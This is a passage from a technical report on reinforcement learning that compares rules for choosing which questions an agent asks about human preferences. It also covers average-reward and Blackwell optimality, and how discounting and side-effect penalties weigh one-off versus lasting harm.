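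If the answers are exact and each concerns one state, squaring does not change the order of the questions, because v²σ² and |v|σ give the same ranking. Squaring matters when answers are noisy and the agent can repeat a question. Suppose the error in each answer has the same variance as the agent's initial uncertainty about that reward. The first answer then removes half of the initial variance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. At γ = 0.999, the agent would ask about the heating 8 times before asking about the garden, and at γ = 0.9999, 93 times.

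These numbers assume that the agent keeps comparing the same two policies. If it redraws its candidates after each answer, they will soon all use the same heating setting. The heating then has v = 0, and the agent moves on to the garden. However, redrawing takes a lot of computation, and the paper includes experiments without it.

In those experiments, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a simulated expert rated short clips of its behaviour. The table gives the shortfall in total reward after 20 questions:

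| Way of choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Directed, candidates refreshed 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Directed, candidates refreshed once | 7.6 | 12 |

Refreshing the candidates 20 times took about 40 hours of computation, compared with 10 to 20 hours for a single refresh and two to three hours for the undirected methods. The directed agent's first queries were about clips near the starting point, and its queries turned to other parts of the corridor as its policy began to move. The undirected methods' queries were spread over the whole corridor.

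The advantage was smaller in other tests. In a 50-step driving simulation, the directed method did only slightly better than choosing questions to get the most information about the reward. On eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few. In the smaller test worlds, its reward estimates were usually less accurate across all states, even though its policies were better.

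### Labels for recorded behaviour

Some agents learn from a stored record of behaviour in which people can label only a few states with rewards. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing those states, including one that favours the states that occur most often. Choosing uniformly at random was surprisingly effective when rarely visited states were worth labelling. The best choices included rewards along the best route and rewards that help the agent return to good behaviour after leaving that route. A rule that only counts visits can miss the second kind.

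The reward an agent assumes for unlabelled states also matters. Chaudhari and colleagues use a learner that assumes either zero or the lowest possible reward. If harms have negative rewards, assuming zero makes the agent treat every unlabelled harm as harmless, while assuming the lowest reward makes it avoid every unlabelled state.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, keep the labels and fit a reward model to them. They prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one:

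shortfall ≤ data term + (2α/(1 − γ)) × √(Σ d*(s, a)σ(s, a)²)

The data term depends only on the record. Here α is a confidence factor, σ(s, a) is the model's uncertainty, and d*(s, a) is the share of discounted visits under the truly best policy. The factor 1/(1 − γ) applies equally to all states, so only the share d* affects their order. Visits therefore count once in this formula, not twice. An agent that weighted the variances in the garden example this way would put the garden first up to a horizon of 22,501 steps.

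The formula uses visits to states under one policy, whereas *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* uses differences in visits between two policies. The formula therefore gives weight to unavoidable states, and none to a state that the best policy avoids. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the practical method, SURE, favours uncertain states from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable. It also lowers each estimated reward by a margin for uncertainty, which steers the agent away from unlabelled harms. With few labels, SURE performed almost as well as full labelling in tests across several domains.

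### Learning all rewards equally well

Other rules are designed to learn the whole reward function accurately. Volume removal keeps the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far and selects the comparison that should eliminate the most of them. It often got stuck in the experiments in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Information-gain rules select the question whose answer should reveal the most about the reward function.

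When the questions are about single states, information gain does not depend on the horizon, but it does depend on how the designer models the agent's beliefs. If the beliefs are Gaussian and the answers are equally noisy, the agent asks about the reward with the largest variance, which at every horizon is the garden's (9, versus 0.0004 for the heating). With the original two-valued beliefs, the agent always asks about the heating, because that answer gives more bits of information.

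The horizon matters again when a person compares whole runs. Suppose one run crosses the garden and uses setting Y for 999 steps, and the other takes the detour and uses setting X. Uncertainty about the heating contributes a standard deviation of about 20 to the difference in total reward, while uncertainty about the garden contributes only 3, so the person's choice will mostly reflect their preference about the heating.

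For the example as a whole, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it weighs | When the garden question comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | gain from a better plan | up to 81 steps |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | squared visit difference × variance | up to 151 steps |
| Current solution | visits × gap | up to 251 steps |
| Variance weighted by visits | visits × variance | up to 22,501 steps |
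| Halve largest gap | gap | always |
| Information gain, Gaussian beliefs | variance | always |
| Information gain, two-valued beliefs | bits | never |

An agent that learns all rewards equally well wastes questions on details that don't change its decisions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent seeking information about the reward may try to measure precisely how bad a state is when it already knows to avoid that state. The paper proposes a rule that focuses on the policy, which makes such questions unnecessary.

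Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, find the same waste in how human preferences are collected to train language models. Two popular methods are D-optimal design, which aims to reduce overall uncertainty, and G-optimal design, which aims to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty. Neither accounts for whether the agent already knows which of two responses people prefer. If the plausible range for the difference in quality lies entirely above zero, the comparison is settled, however wide the range is. Zhao and Jun therefore direct more questions to near-ties. They aim to rank every pair correctly, so a pair that comes up once counts as much as one that comes up daily. They also don't consider how much harm a wrong ranking would do, which may be little for a near-tie.

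Broad knowledge of the rewards can help an agent later, when its circumstances change. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people who compare control settings of an assistive robot. To predict preferences with 10 percent error, the learner needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a new rule that judges each question by how much it would clarify a whole region of close choices. The new rule and information gain did about equally well when the learner then picked the best setting from the original range. The new rule came closest to the best setting when the learner had to reuse the learned preferences under 210 new sets of constraints.

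An answer about the garden could likewise be useful in later jobs at other houses. An agent using a rule that values answers only by the current plan ignores this later use, so it asks about one-off harms less than it should. The simulation does not test such harms, because its rewards depend on the overall outcome of each setting, not on what a person goes through along the way.

### How much is worth learning at all

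The rules so far determine which question the agent asks first. Satisficing methods, which settle for a good enough choice, also determine when it has learned enough. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates this with an unlimited number of options, each with a fixed payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and revealed by a single try. An agent that uses Thompson sampling never repeats an option, because there is always an untried one that might be better. Its total discounted loss, compared with the best option, is 1/(2(1 − γ)). An agent that settles for the first option within a suitable distance ε of the best loses at most 1/√(1 − γ). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, the first agent loses 5,000 and the second at most 100.

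The second figure comes from minimizing the agent's total loss. The agent needs about 1/ε tries to find an option within ε of the best, and it loses about half a point on each. After that, it loses ε/2 per step on average. The total loss is about 1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − γ)), which is smallest at ε = √(1 − γ). With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent should accept anything within 0.1 of the best, which takes about 10 tries to find. If the horizon is 10,000 steps, the threshold tightens to 0.01 and the search takes about 100 tries.

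If each try is a question to a person, such as whether a certain room temperature is comfortable, a single recurring preference can take ten times as many questions when the horizon is a hundred times as long. The agent doesn't need such precision about the garden, because it only has to know whether the harm exceeds the loss of 2 from the detour. A longer horizon can therefore leave no questions for the garden in a fixed query budget, even when the agent has only one recurring preference to learn.

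Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work out for itself how precise to be. They use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. The agent looks for a learning target χ, such as a good enough action, that requires little information about the environment ℰ:

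R(D) = min I(ℰ; χ), subject to an expected loss of at most D

In practice, the agent minimises I(ℰ; χ) + β × expected loss, where I(ℰ; χ) is the amount of information in bits and the loss is the squared shortfall in reward. A large β makes the agent look for the best action, while a small β lets it settle for less. In tests with 50 options, the method brought small gains with all-or-nothing payoffs and none with Gaussian payoffs, compared with a version that always aimed for the best option. Arumugam and Van Roy left open how to compute such targets for whole policies, where the loss would be the squared shortfall in total reward.

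Squaring the total would again make the horizon count twice. This report's own calculation uses the garden example over 1,000 heating steps, without discounting, and assumes the agent must settle on one route and one setting. If the agent learns nothing about the garden, its expected squared loss is 0.1 × 8² = 6.4 if it crosses and 0.9 × 2² = 3.6 if it takes the detour, so it takes the detour. If it learns nothing about the heating, its expected squared loss is 0.5 × 20² = 200. The heating loss shrinks in shorter runs, and below 134 steps it is smaller than the garden loss.

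The factor β is the fixed amount by which each bit of information must lower the weighted loss to be worth learning. At β = 0.2, the garden answer lowers the loss by 0.72 and takes 0.47 bits, so it is worth learning at every horizon. The heating answer takes one bit and becomes worth learning after 158 steps, and the agent still learns the garden answer. If the agent could learn only one bit in total, it would use almost all of it on the heating answer in a long enough run.

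## When only the long-run average counts

Some agents have no discount factor and instead maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. A harm that happens once does not affect that average. The mathematics behind these agents also shows exactly how valuable an answer is to an agent with a very long but finite horizon.

### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy is its average reward per step in the long run:

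g(π) = lim (1/T) × E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_{T−1})] as T grows without limit

Any fixed amount of reward or harm, divided by the number of steps T, approaches zero as T grows. As Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, whatever a policy collects in finite time therefore does not affect the average. Moving a harm from step 3 to step 3,000 does not change it. Only rewards in recurrent states count, each weighted by the share of time the agent spends there.

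Two policies can have the same gain and still treat people very differently before they reach their steady state. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as the reason why theorists added a second measure, the bias. It is the total reward that a policy collects above or below its own long-run average:

h(π) = E[(R(s₀) − g) + (R(s₁) − g) + (R(s₂) − g) + …]

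If the policy cycles through its states in a fixed order, this sum never settles, and theorists use its average value instead.

In the garden example, an agent that crosses without asking expects a reward of −1 at step 0 and then earns 0.5 per step from the heating. Its gain is 0.5 and its bias is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The detour has the same gain, but its bias is −2.5.

David Blackwell showed in 1962 how these two numbers relate to discounted value. In the form that Dewanto and Gallagher give, the expansion is

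V(π) = g(π)/(1 − γ) + h(π) + e(π, γ)

where the last term goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For crossing the garden at step 0, the last term is exactly zero, so the value at γ = 0.999 is 500 − 1.5 = 498.5. If a harm of 10 lies 50 steps ahead, it lowers the value by 10γ^50, or about 9.5 at γ = 0.999. The bias counts the full 10, and the vanishing term makes up the difference of 0.5.

### Stricter tests of a policy

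In 1969, Arthur Veinott turned the expansion into a ladder of tests. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every rival policy π and every starting state,

lim [V(π*) − V(π)] / (1 − γ)^n ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1

At the lowest level, n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain, so crossing the garden and taking the detour tie. At n = 0, the difference in value itself must not be negative. A policy passes if it has the highest gain and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias. Such a policy is called bias-optimal. In the garden example, crossing beats the detour by 1 at this level.

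The next criterion, n = 1, divides the difference between two policies' values by 1 − γ, which magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish as γ approaches 1. Suppose two policies each do a harm of 10, one now and the other 50 steps later. They have the same gain and the same bias, and the gap between their values, 10(1 − γ^50), shrinks to zero. Divided by 1 − γ, however, the gap approaches 500, so the policy that postpones the harm ranks higher.

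A Blackwell-optimal policy passes the test at every n. Equivalently, it is the best policy for every discount factor γ from some point up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the standard proof that one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The difference between two policies' values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so unless it is always zero, it is zero at only finitely many points. Beyond the last one, the order of the two policies stays the same.

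A discounted agent may need a long horizon before it chooses the plan with the best long-run average reward. Denis describes an agent that can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward forever, or walk a long way to a place where it earns the maximum. If the tiny reward is 1 percent of the maximum and the walk takes 500 steps, a discounted agent sets off only if its horizon is longer than about 109 steps. If its horizon is only slightly longer than that, the two plans have almost the same value, so a planner with a small error may still choose to stay and earn a hundredth of the best possible average.

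### Splitting the worth of an answer

The next result is an original derivation. Suppose there are finitely many policies and finitely many reward hypotheses θ, with probabilities b(θ). For each θ there is a Blackwell-optimal policy π_θ, which the agent would follow if it knew θ and had a long enough horizon. There is also one for the average of the reward functions, π̄, which it would follow without asking. Each is best above its own threshold for γ. Because there are only finitely many thresholds, the agent's plans stop changing above the highest one, and the value of information is

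VoI = Σ b(θ) V(π_θ, θ) − Σ b(θ) V(π̄, θ)

Substituting the expansion for each value gives

VoI = G/(1 − γ) + B + a vanishing term

G = E_θ[max_π g(π, θ)] − max_π E_θ[g(π, θ)]

B = E_θ[h(π_θ, θ)] − E_θ[h(π̄, θ)]

G, the gain part, is the amount the answer adds to the average reward per step, and its contribution grows with the horizon. B, the bias part, is a fixed number. The same formulas hold for answers that are sometimes wrong if θ stands for the possible answers and each reward function is the expected reward function given that answer.

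The gain part is zero exactly when a single policy has the highest gain under every hypothesis. The agent can then follow that policy without asking and lose nothing in the long run. Otherwise, every policy has less than the highest gain under at least one hypothesis, and G is positive.

A question about interim harm alone concerns rewards in states that are transient under every policy. These rewards do not affect any policy's gain, so the same policy has the highest gain whatever the answer, and G is zero however severe the harm. G is still zero if the agent could stay in the garden forever, as long as staying would never raise its long-run average above what it gets by leaving. An answer about lasting damage can have a positive gain part, because that damage changes the long-run average.

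| Question | Gain part | Bias part | Worth at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, crossed once at step 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Garden, crossed once at step 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Heating setting | 0.01 | −0.01 | 9.99 |
| Garden, crossed at every step | 0.8 | 0 | 800 |

The heating answer has a negative bias part because the heating starts at step 1, so the answer earns nothing at step 0. A bias part can be negative only when the gain part is positive, since an answer's total worth is never below zero.

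The split describes long horizons, but a similar bound holds at every horizon. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, use the fact that V(π) differs from g(π)/(1 − γ) by at most the span of the bias, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values across starting states. Applying this to the plans with and without the answer shows that VoI differs from G/(1 − γ) by at most twice the largest span. For the garden question, this bound is about 21, much looser than the earlier bound of 0.9 based on visit counts.

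The ranking of questions therefore stops changing beyond some horizon. Every question with a positive gain part then comes before every question without one, and the bias part only breaks ties. Even a heating answer worth a millionth of a point per step overtakes the garden answer at a horizon of about 800,000 steps, which is nine days if a step is a second and more than 2,000 years if a step is a day. So how much the limit matters in practice depends on the length of a step as well as on the discount factor.

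### A price that also averages out

An agent that maximises only the gain is indifferent between asking about interim harm and not asking, because neither the harm nor a one-off penalty for asking affects the long-run average. If the garden question carries a penalty of 0.5, asking it changes the agent's expected total by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and its gain by zero. The agent would also be indifferent at a penalty of 5, which far exceeds the answer's expected benefit of 0.8.

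Such an agent's choice depends on how its program breaks ties. It may take the first action on a list, pick at random or choose based on a rounding error. Bias optimality breaks ties sensibly because the bias includes both the harm and the price of asking. A bias-optimal agent asks about the garden at a price of 0.5 but not at a price of 5, just as an agent with any finite horizon would.

| Situation | Agent that maximises gain alone | Bias-optimal agent |
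|---|---|---|
| Garden question at a one-off price of 0.5 | indifferent | asks |
| Garden question at a one-off price of 5 | indifferent | does not ask |
| Heating question at a one-off price of 5 | asks | asks |
| One free question in all | asks about heating | asks about heating |
| One free question per step | indifferent to the order | asks about garden first |

Both agents would accept any one-off loss to get the heating answer, even 1,000, because a higher average eventually makes up for it. A recurring loss lowers the average. An agent that crosses the garden every day and gives up 0.5 each day to ask about that day's crossing gains 0.3 per day.

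If the agent can ask only one question in all, asking about the garden would give up the heating answer and lower the gain by 0.01, so bias optimality doesn't help. If it can ask one question per step, asking about the garden first delays the heating answer by a single step. This order loses 0.01 once and adds 0.8, so the bias-optimal agent chooses it despite its infinite planning horizon.

A safety limit on average harm doesn't rule out one-time harm either. Wei and colleagues study agents that maximise their average reward while keeping the average of a second score, which could measure safety or resource use, above a set level. In the strict version, the agent must meet that level exactly. But a harm of 10 that happens once has a long-run average of zero, so the agent could cross the garden even if average harm had to be zero.

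### The shortest way to the best average

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, tested what happens when a learning algorithm pursues the gain and disregards the rewards on the way. They used multichain processes, in which an agent can settle in different regions and may be unable to leave again. Their base algorithm knows which moves are possible but has to learn the odds and the rewards. It works as follows:

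1. It divides the states into regions where the agent could stay forever and transient states in between.
2. It learns the best average reward the agent can get by staying in each region.
3. It decides for each region whether to stay or leave, counting every reward on the way as zero.
4. If the decision is to leave, it heads for the chosen exit by the route with the fewest expected steps.

Yu and Heidt prove that this algorithm eventually finds a policy with the highest gain from every starting state. They also give a small example of what can go wrong. Three states form a loop that yields 2/3 per step, and the first state has an exit to a place that yields 1 per step forever. An agent in the second state can go straight back to the first for a reward of −K, or go through the third and collect 2.

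Both routes have a gain of 1, and the algorithm takes the direct one. Before the exit, it collects K + 2 less than it would have on the longer route, where K can be arbitrarily large. The longer route takes one extra step, which delays the final reward and loses 1, so the difference in bias is K + 1.

In a second example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of zero per step, or leave for another place that also yields zero per step. Leaving brings a one-time reward of either +1 or −1. The gain is zero in every case, so step 3 of the algorithm is the same whether leaving is good or bad. Choosing a better route would not help, because there is only one.

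The main experiment used 100 randomly generated processes with 20 to 147 states each. After 750,000 rounds of learning, the base algorithm achieved the highest gain from about 96 percent of starting states, more than either of two variants that also consider the rewards collected along the way. But in some processes it collected very low rewards before settling down. In the worst, process 43, these averaged about −1,380 over all starting states. The algorithm's routes led through several states with rewards between −8 and −5 per step, while the bias-optimal policy crossed the same regions by paths with rewards of up to +10 per step. Such losses add up when the agent passes through several regions in turn.

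The first variant goes beyond the gain and approximately solves a second equation, which assigns each state a relative value:

g(s) + h(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the maximum covers only actions that preserve the highest gain. A low-reward step lowers the relative value of the states that lead to it, so the agent avoids the step if a better route exists. The second variant subtracts the estimated gain from every reward, learns discounted values for the remainder, and chooses among the actions that look nearly best. Both variants stayed close to the bias-optimal benchmark in nearly all 100 processes, but they achieved the highest gain from a slightly smaller share of starting states.

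Subtracting the gain makes small differences in value easier to detect. At γ = 0.999, crossing the garden has a value of 498.5 and the detour 497.5, so a planner with an error of half a percent can't reliably tell them apart. After subtraction, the values are −1.5 and −2.5, and they stay the same as γ approaches 1.

Yu and Heidt describe these experiments as preliminary, and they built the test processes partly to bring out such failures. In 98 of the 100 processes, at least one region offered the same gain for staying as for leaving. Such ties may be rare elsewhere, but the failure in process 43 can occur without one, because any two routes that are sure to reach the same exit lead to the same gain, whatever happens along them. But 24 processes had no region that was strictly worth leaving, which gave this failure fewer chances to occur.

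The base algorithm had sampled the rewards of the bad states, but it chose its route only by the number of steps. A person's answer about what it is like to be in the way would not have changed that route. More questions would not help an agent built like this until its rule for choosing routes changed.

A discounted agent does not have this defect, even with an extremely long horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite problem has a discount factor below 1 beyond which all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal, and therefore bias-optimal. They also give a formula for a discount factor γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, whatever the structure of the process. An agent with that γ would take the longer route in the first example.

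### Why the way back still matters

An agent that maximises the gain does have a reason to learn about transient states, though a different one. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies an agent that learns from a stored record of transitions and cannot try anything out. The agent knows the rewards but has to work out from the record where each action leads. Records from the best policy's steady state may not be enough for this, even though only the average counts.

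Data from the best policy's steady state are not enough to learn that policy. A simplified version of Zurek and colleagues' counterexample has two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the first and nothing in the second, and in either state it can choose "stay" or "leave". "Leave" succeeds once in a million tries in the first state and once in a hundred in the second. The best policy stays in the first state forever, so its steady state doesn't include the second.

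With a million records of each action in the first state, there is a 37 percent chance that none shows the agent leaving. The two actions then look identical, and the agent may pick "leave". That would do little harm if the agent knew how to return, because it would spend only about 0.01 percent of its time in the second state. But without records from the second state, it can't tell which action leads back. If it guesses "stay" there, it will eventually move to the second state and remain, and its average reward will be zero.

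More records from the first state do not remove the problem, because for any number of them there is a process in which the slip is rare enough to go unseen. Zurek and colleagues prove this for all learning algorithms, including randomized ones. In their examples, the agent's average per step can be more than 0.5 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, however many steady-state records it has. Such a rare slip would hardly affect a short-horizon agent that starts in the first state.

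They also prove that a limited number of extra records is enough. For each state s, the agent needs roughly

m × μ(s) + a fixed number of order T²

records of the best policy's action. Here μ(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends in s in the long run, and T measures how long that policy takes to reach a central state from the worst starting point. As m grows, the shortfall in average reward falls in proportion to 1/√m. For a transient state μ(s) is zero, so only the fixed number remains, and it hardly rises with m. In the two-state example, 1,000 records of "leave" in the second state would almost certainly include a successful return.

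Wei and colleagues find a related effect for agents that can sample any action any number of times. The number of samples the method needs rises with the longest expected time any policy takes to reach its recurrent states, even though rewards received before reaching those states do not affect the long-run average.

These results concern where actions lead rather than what people want. Knowing the way back from the second state has a positive gain part, because without it the agent can lose its whole average reward, but knowing how much someone suffers during a brief stay there has no gain part. An agent that maximises only the gain would therefore have good reason to find out whether the garden path leads to the heating system, but not whether anyone minds the agent crossing.

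## Lasting damage and the opposite error of short horizons

As an agent's horizon grows, a one-off harm counts for less relative to everything else, but damage that continues at every later step does not, because its total also grows with the horizon. With lasting damage, a short horizon rather than a long one therefore leads the agent to neglect what people want.

### A garden that does not recover

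Suppose that crossing the garden tramples plants that never grow back. This version is also original, with invented numbers. As before, there is a 10 percent chance that people mind, and the detour loses 2. But if people mind, they now lose 0.1 at the crossing and another 0.1 at every later step, instead of 10 all at once. The agent counts this loss as 0.1/(1 − γ), a tenth of its horizon in steps.

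| γ | Loss if people mind | Plan without asking | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | cross | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | cross | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 100 | detour | 1.8 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent would cross even if it knew that people minded, because it counts their loss as 1 and the detour as 2. The answer is therefore worth nothing to it. At γ = 0.99, the loss adds up to 10, as in the original example, and the answer is again worth 0.8. At γ = 0.999, the expected loss from crossing is 10, so without an answer the agent takes the detour. The answer could then only spare it a needless detour, as with a very severe one-off harm, and is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a horizon below 20 steps, the agent crosses whatever the answer, and above 200 it avoids the garden unless someone tells it that nobody minds.

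An agent can therefore ask less about a preference without protecting it less. If the agent may ask only one question, it asks about the heating at every horizon, because that answer is always worth more than the one about this garden. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it still does no damage because it takes the detour. With a horizon of 10 or 100 steps, it tramples the plants, and one time in ten people mind. In the original example, where the harm happens once, the agent with the 1,000-step horizon also skips the garden question but crosses the garden, so counting its questions alone would not distinguish the two cases.

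The answer's worth stops rising at 1.8 because the detour loses 2 only once. If sparing the garden meant giving up 0.05 at every step, the agent would cross without the answer, because the expected damage is only 0.01 per step. The answer would then be worth 0.005 per step, or 5 at γ = 0.999. Unlike this answer, the one about the single detour has no gain part, because the detour gives the best long-run average whether or not people mind.

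The far-sighted agent's caution also depends on its beliefs. It takes the detour unasked only if its horizon exceeds 20 divided by the probability it assigns to people minding. If that probability is one in a thousand, the horizon must exceed 20,000 steps. If the designers never thought of the harm and the agent gives it zero probability, the agent crosses however long its horizon is.

### Penalties for lost options

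Researchers developed side-effect penalties for harms that designers fail to foresee. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(state, baseline)

The baseline is a comparison state, often the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Three well-known methods base d, or a reward that serves the same purpose, on the options that remain open.

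*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty called relative reachability. The paper defines the reachability of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route. The penalty is the average drop in reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. In one test, the agent can take the shortest path to a goal by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer path by pushing the box aside. The agent can't restore the starting position exactly after either path, so a simpler penalty for irreversible change is equally large for both. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more because that makes more states unreachable, so the agent takes the longer path.

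Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent 30 random auxiliary reward functions and penalised

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The random rewards contain no information about what people want, but an action that makes many arbitrary goals easier or harder to achieve probably affects the goals people have too. In their tests, five such functions were enough.

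The third method rewards the agent for remaining able to do a later task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. At each step, the current task ends with probability 1 − γ and a random new one begins. In small grid worlds with vases and boxes, an agent without this reward caused one or two side effects per episode, and an agent that computed the reward exactly caused none. An agent that used a neural-network approximation averaged between 0.12 and 0.53 per episode.

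| Method | What the agent should preserve | Discount factor in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | access to states | 0.99, or 1 (no discounting) |
| Attainable utility | value under random rewards | 0.996 by default |
| Future tasks | ability to finish a later task | 0.99, or 0.95 with a neural network |

All three methods should protect the box of letters from the first example, since no later action can bring the letters back. They give much less protection to the nurse who loses a day's sleep, because a week later every state is as easy to reach as it would have been without the drilling, and every later job is still possible. Without discounting, relative reachability gives no penalty for a change that someone could reverse. It wouldn't even penalize a fan that hums all night for years, as long as the robot could switch it off, even if it never does.

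With discounting, a temporary disturbance receives a small penalty, and a longer horizon makes it smaller relative to the penalty for permanent damage. The derivation below is original to this report. The future-task reward gives the options available j steps from now a weight of (1 − γ)γ^j. The version of relative reachability that simulates what would follow if the agent now did nothing uses the same weights. If a disturbance closes off some options for k steps and then ends, its penalty is therefore at most 1 − γ^k of the penalty for closing them off permanently. For ten steps, that limit is 40 percent at γ = 0.95, 9.6 percent at γ = 0.99 and 1 percent at γ = 0.999.

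This share does not depend on how much the disturbance hurts. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their measure counts the time it takes to reach a state but not the reward lost on the way. If the agent can restore a state in one step, the penalty is the same whether that step is harmless or very painful. They suggested adding a term for such losses, and weights for the states people care about most. Lindner and colleagues object more broadly that these penalties grow with the size of a change, when only some changes are bad. To tell a harmful change from a harmless one, the agent still needs to know something about what people value, which it might learn by asking them.

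The tests do not reveal this gap. In the grid world that Turner and colleagues call Damage, the agent has to get past a person who paces back and forth, and a collision removes that person from the grid. The penalty can measure this change because it is permanent. A collision that hurt the person but left them on the grid would have been a better test for interim harm.

Lasting damage can also escape these penalties if it is delayed. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. Some versions of the penalties compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is then penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, doing nothing also breaks the vase, so the robot has no incentive to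 close the door. It does have that incentive if the penalty instead compares outcomes with a world in which the robot never acted.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ while the agent operates, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers can also replace the auxiliary values with other scores. These scores could cover a lost night's sleep, but only if designers first classify it as undesirable.

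A later theoretical account shows why penalties of this kind neglect interim harm. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe an assistance game in which the person reveals the true reward function at some random time t and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. They prove that the agent should maximise

(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)]

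R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and POWER is the average reward per step that the agent can expect once it knows the true function. The first term covers everything before the correction, and its factor 1 − γ goes to zero as the horizon grows, so at γ = 1 only the options that remain at the time of the correction count. A one-off harm of 10 that is certain to occur at step 0 lowers the total by 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.01 at γ = 0.999, while a lasting loss of 0.1 per step lowers it by about 0.1 in both cases.

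### Whose horizon should count

The agent's ranking of questions is right, even when it leaves out the garden, if people weigh later steps exactly as the agent does. Otherwise, the ranking can be wrong in either direction. The table gives an original calculation of how much people lose, measured by their own discount factor, when the agent uses a different one. The agent may ask one question in the one-off version and none in the lasting version.

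| People's horizon | Agent's horizon | Lost in the one-off version | Lost in the lasting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 10 steps | 9.19 | 8 |

In the first row, the agent asks about the heating when people would rather it asked about the garden, and in the lasting version it takes a detour they think is unnecessary. In the second row, it uses its question on the garden, and in the lasting version it tramples plants whose loss people will feel for a long time. The numbers in the second row are larger partly because people with long horizons have more at stake.

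A discount factor also weights outcomes only by when they happen, not by whom they affect. The owner of the flat enjoys the right temperature for years, while the nurse next door puts up with the noise. Even if γ = 0.999 describes the owner's patience perfectly, it doesn't determine how many slightly warmer days for the owner make up for one bad day for the nurse.

In practice, the discount factor often has little to do with anyone's preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, economists put much of their effort into estimating objectives from data, whereas engineers typically take the objective as given and look for a good policy. The discount factor is part of that objective, and designers may choose it for their own reasons, such as making an agent hurry. An undiscounted agent that is rewarded only for reaching a goal has no reason to get there sooner.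 *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but that researchers usually lower it for neural-network agents to make learning more stable, even when the task involves no discounting.

In Turner and colleagues' work on side effects, a low γ led the penalty to discourage the agent from moving at all, because the auxiliary values depended too much on its immediate surroundings. With γ close to 1, those values took too many samples to learn. The best setting in the box test was about 0.996. This setting reflects how quickly a program can learn in a small grid and doesn't measure how long people would mind a box in a corner.

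Researchers may not notice such a mismatch, because they usually leave the discount factor out when they report results. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that agents are therefore scored on a different objective from the one they optimise. On Atari games, for instance, the score is normally the undiscounted total.

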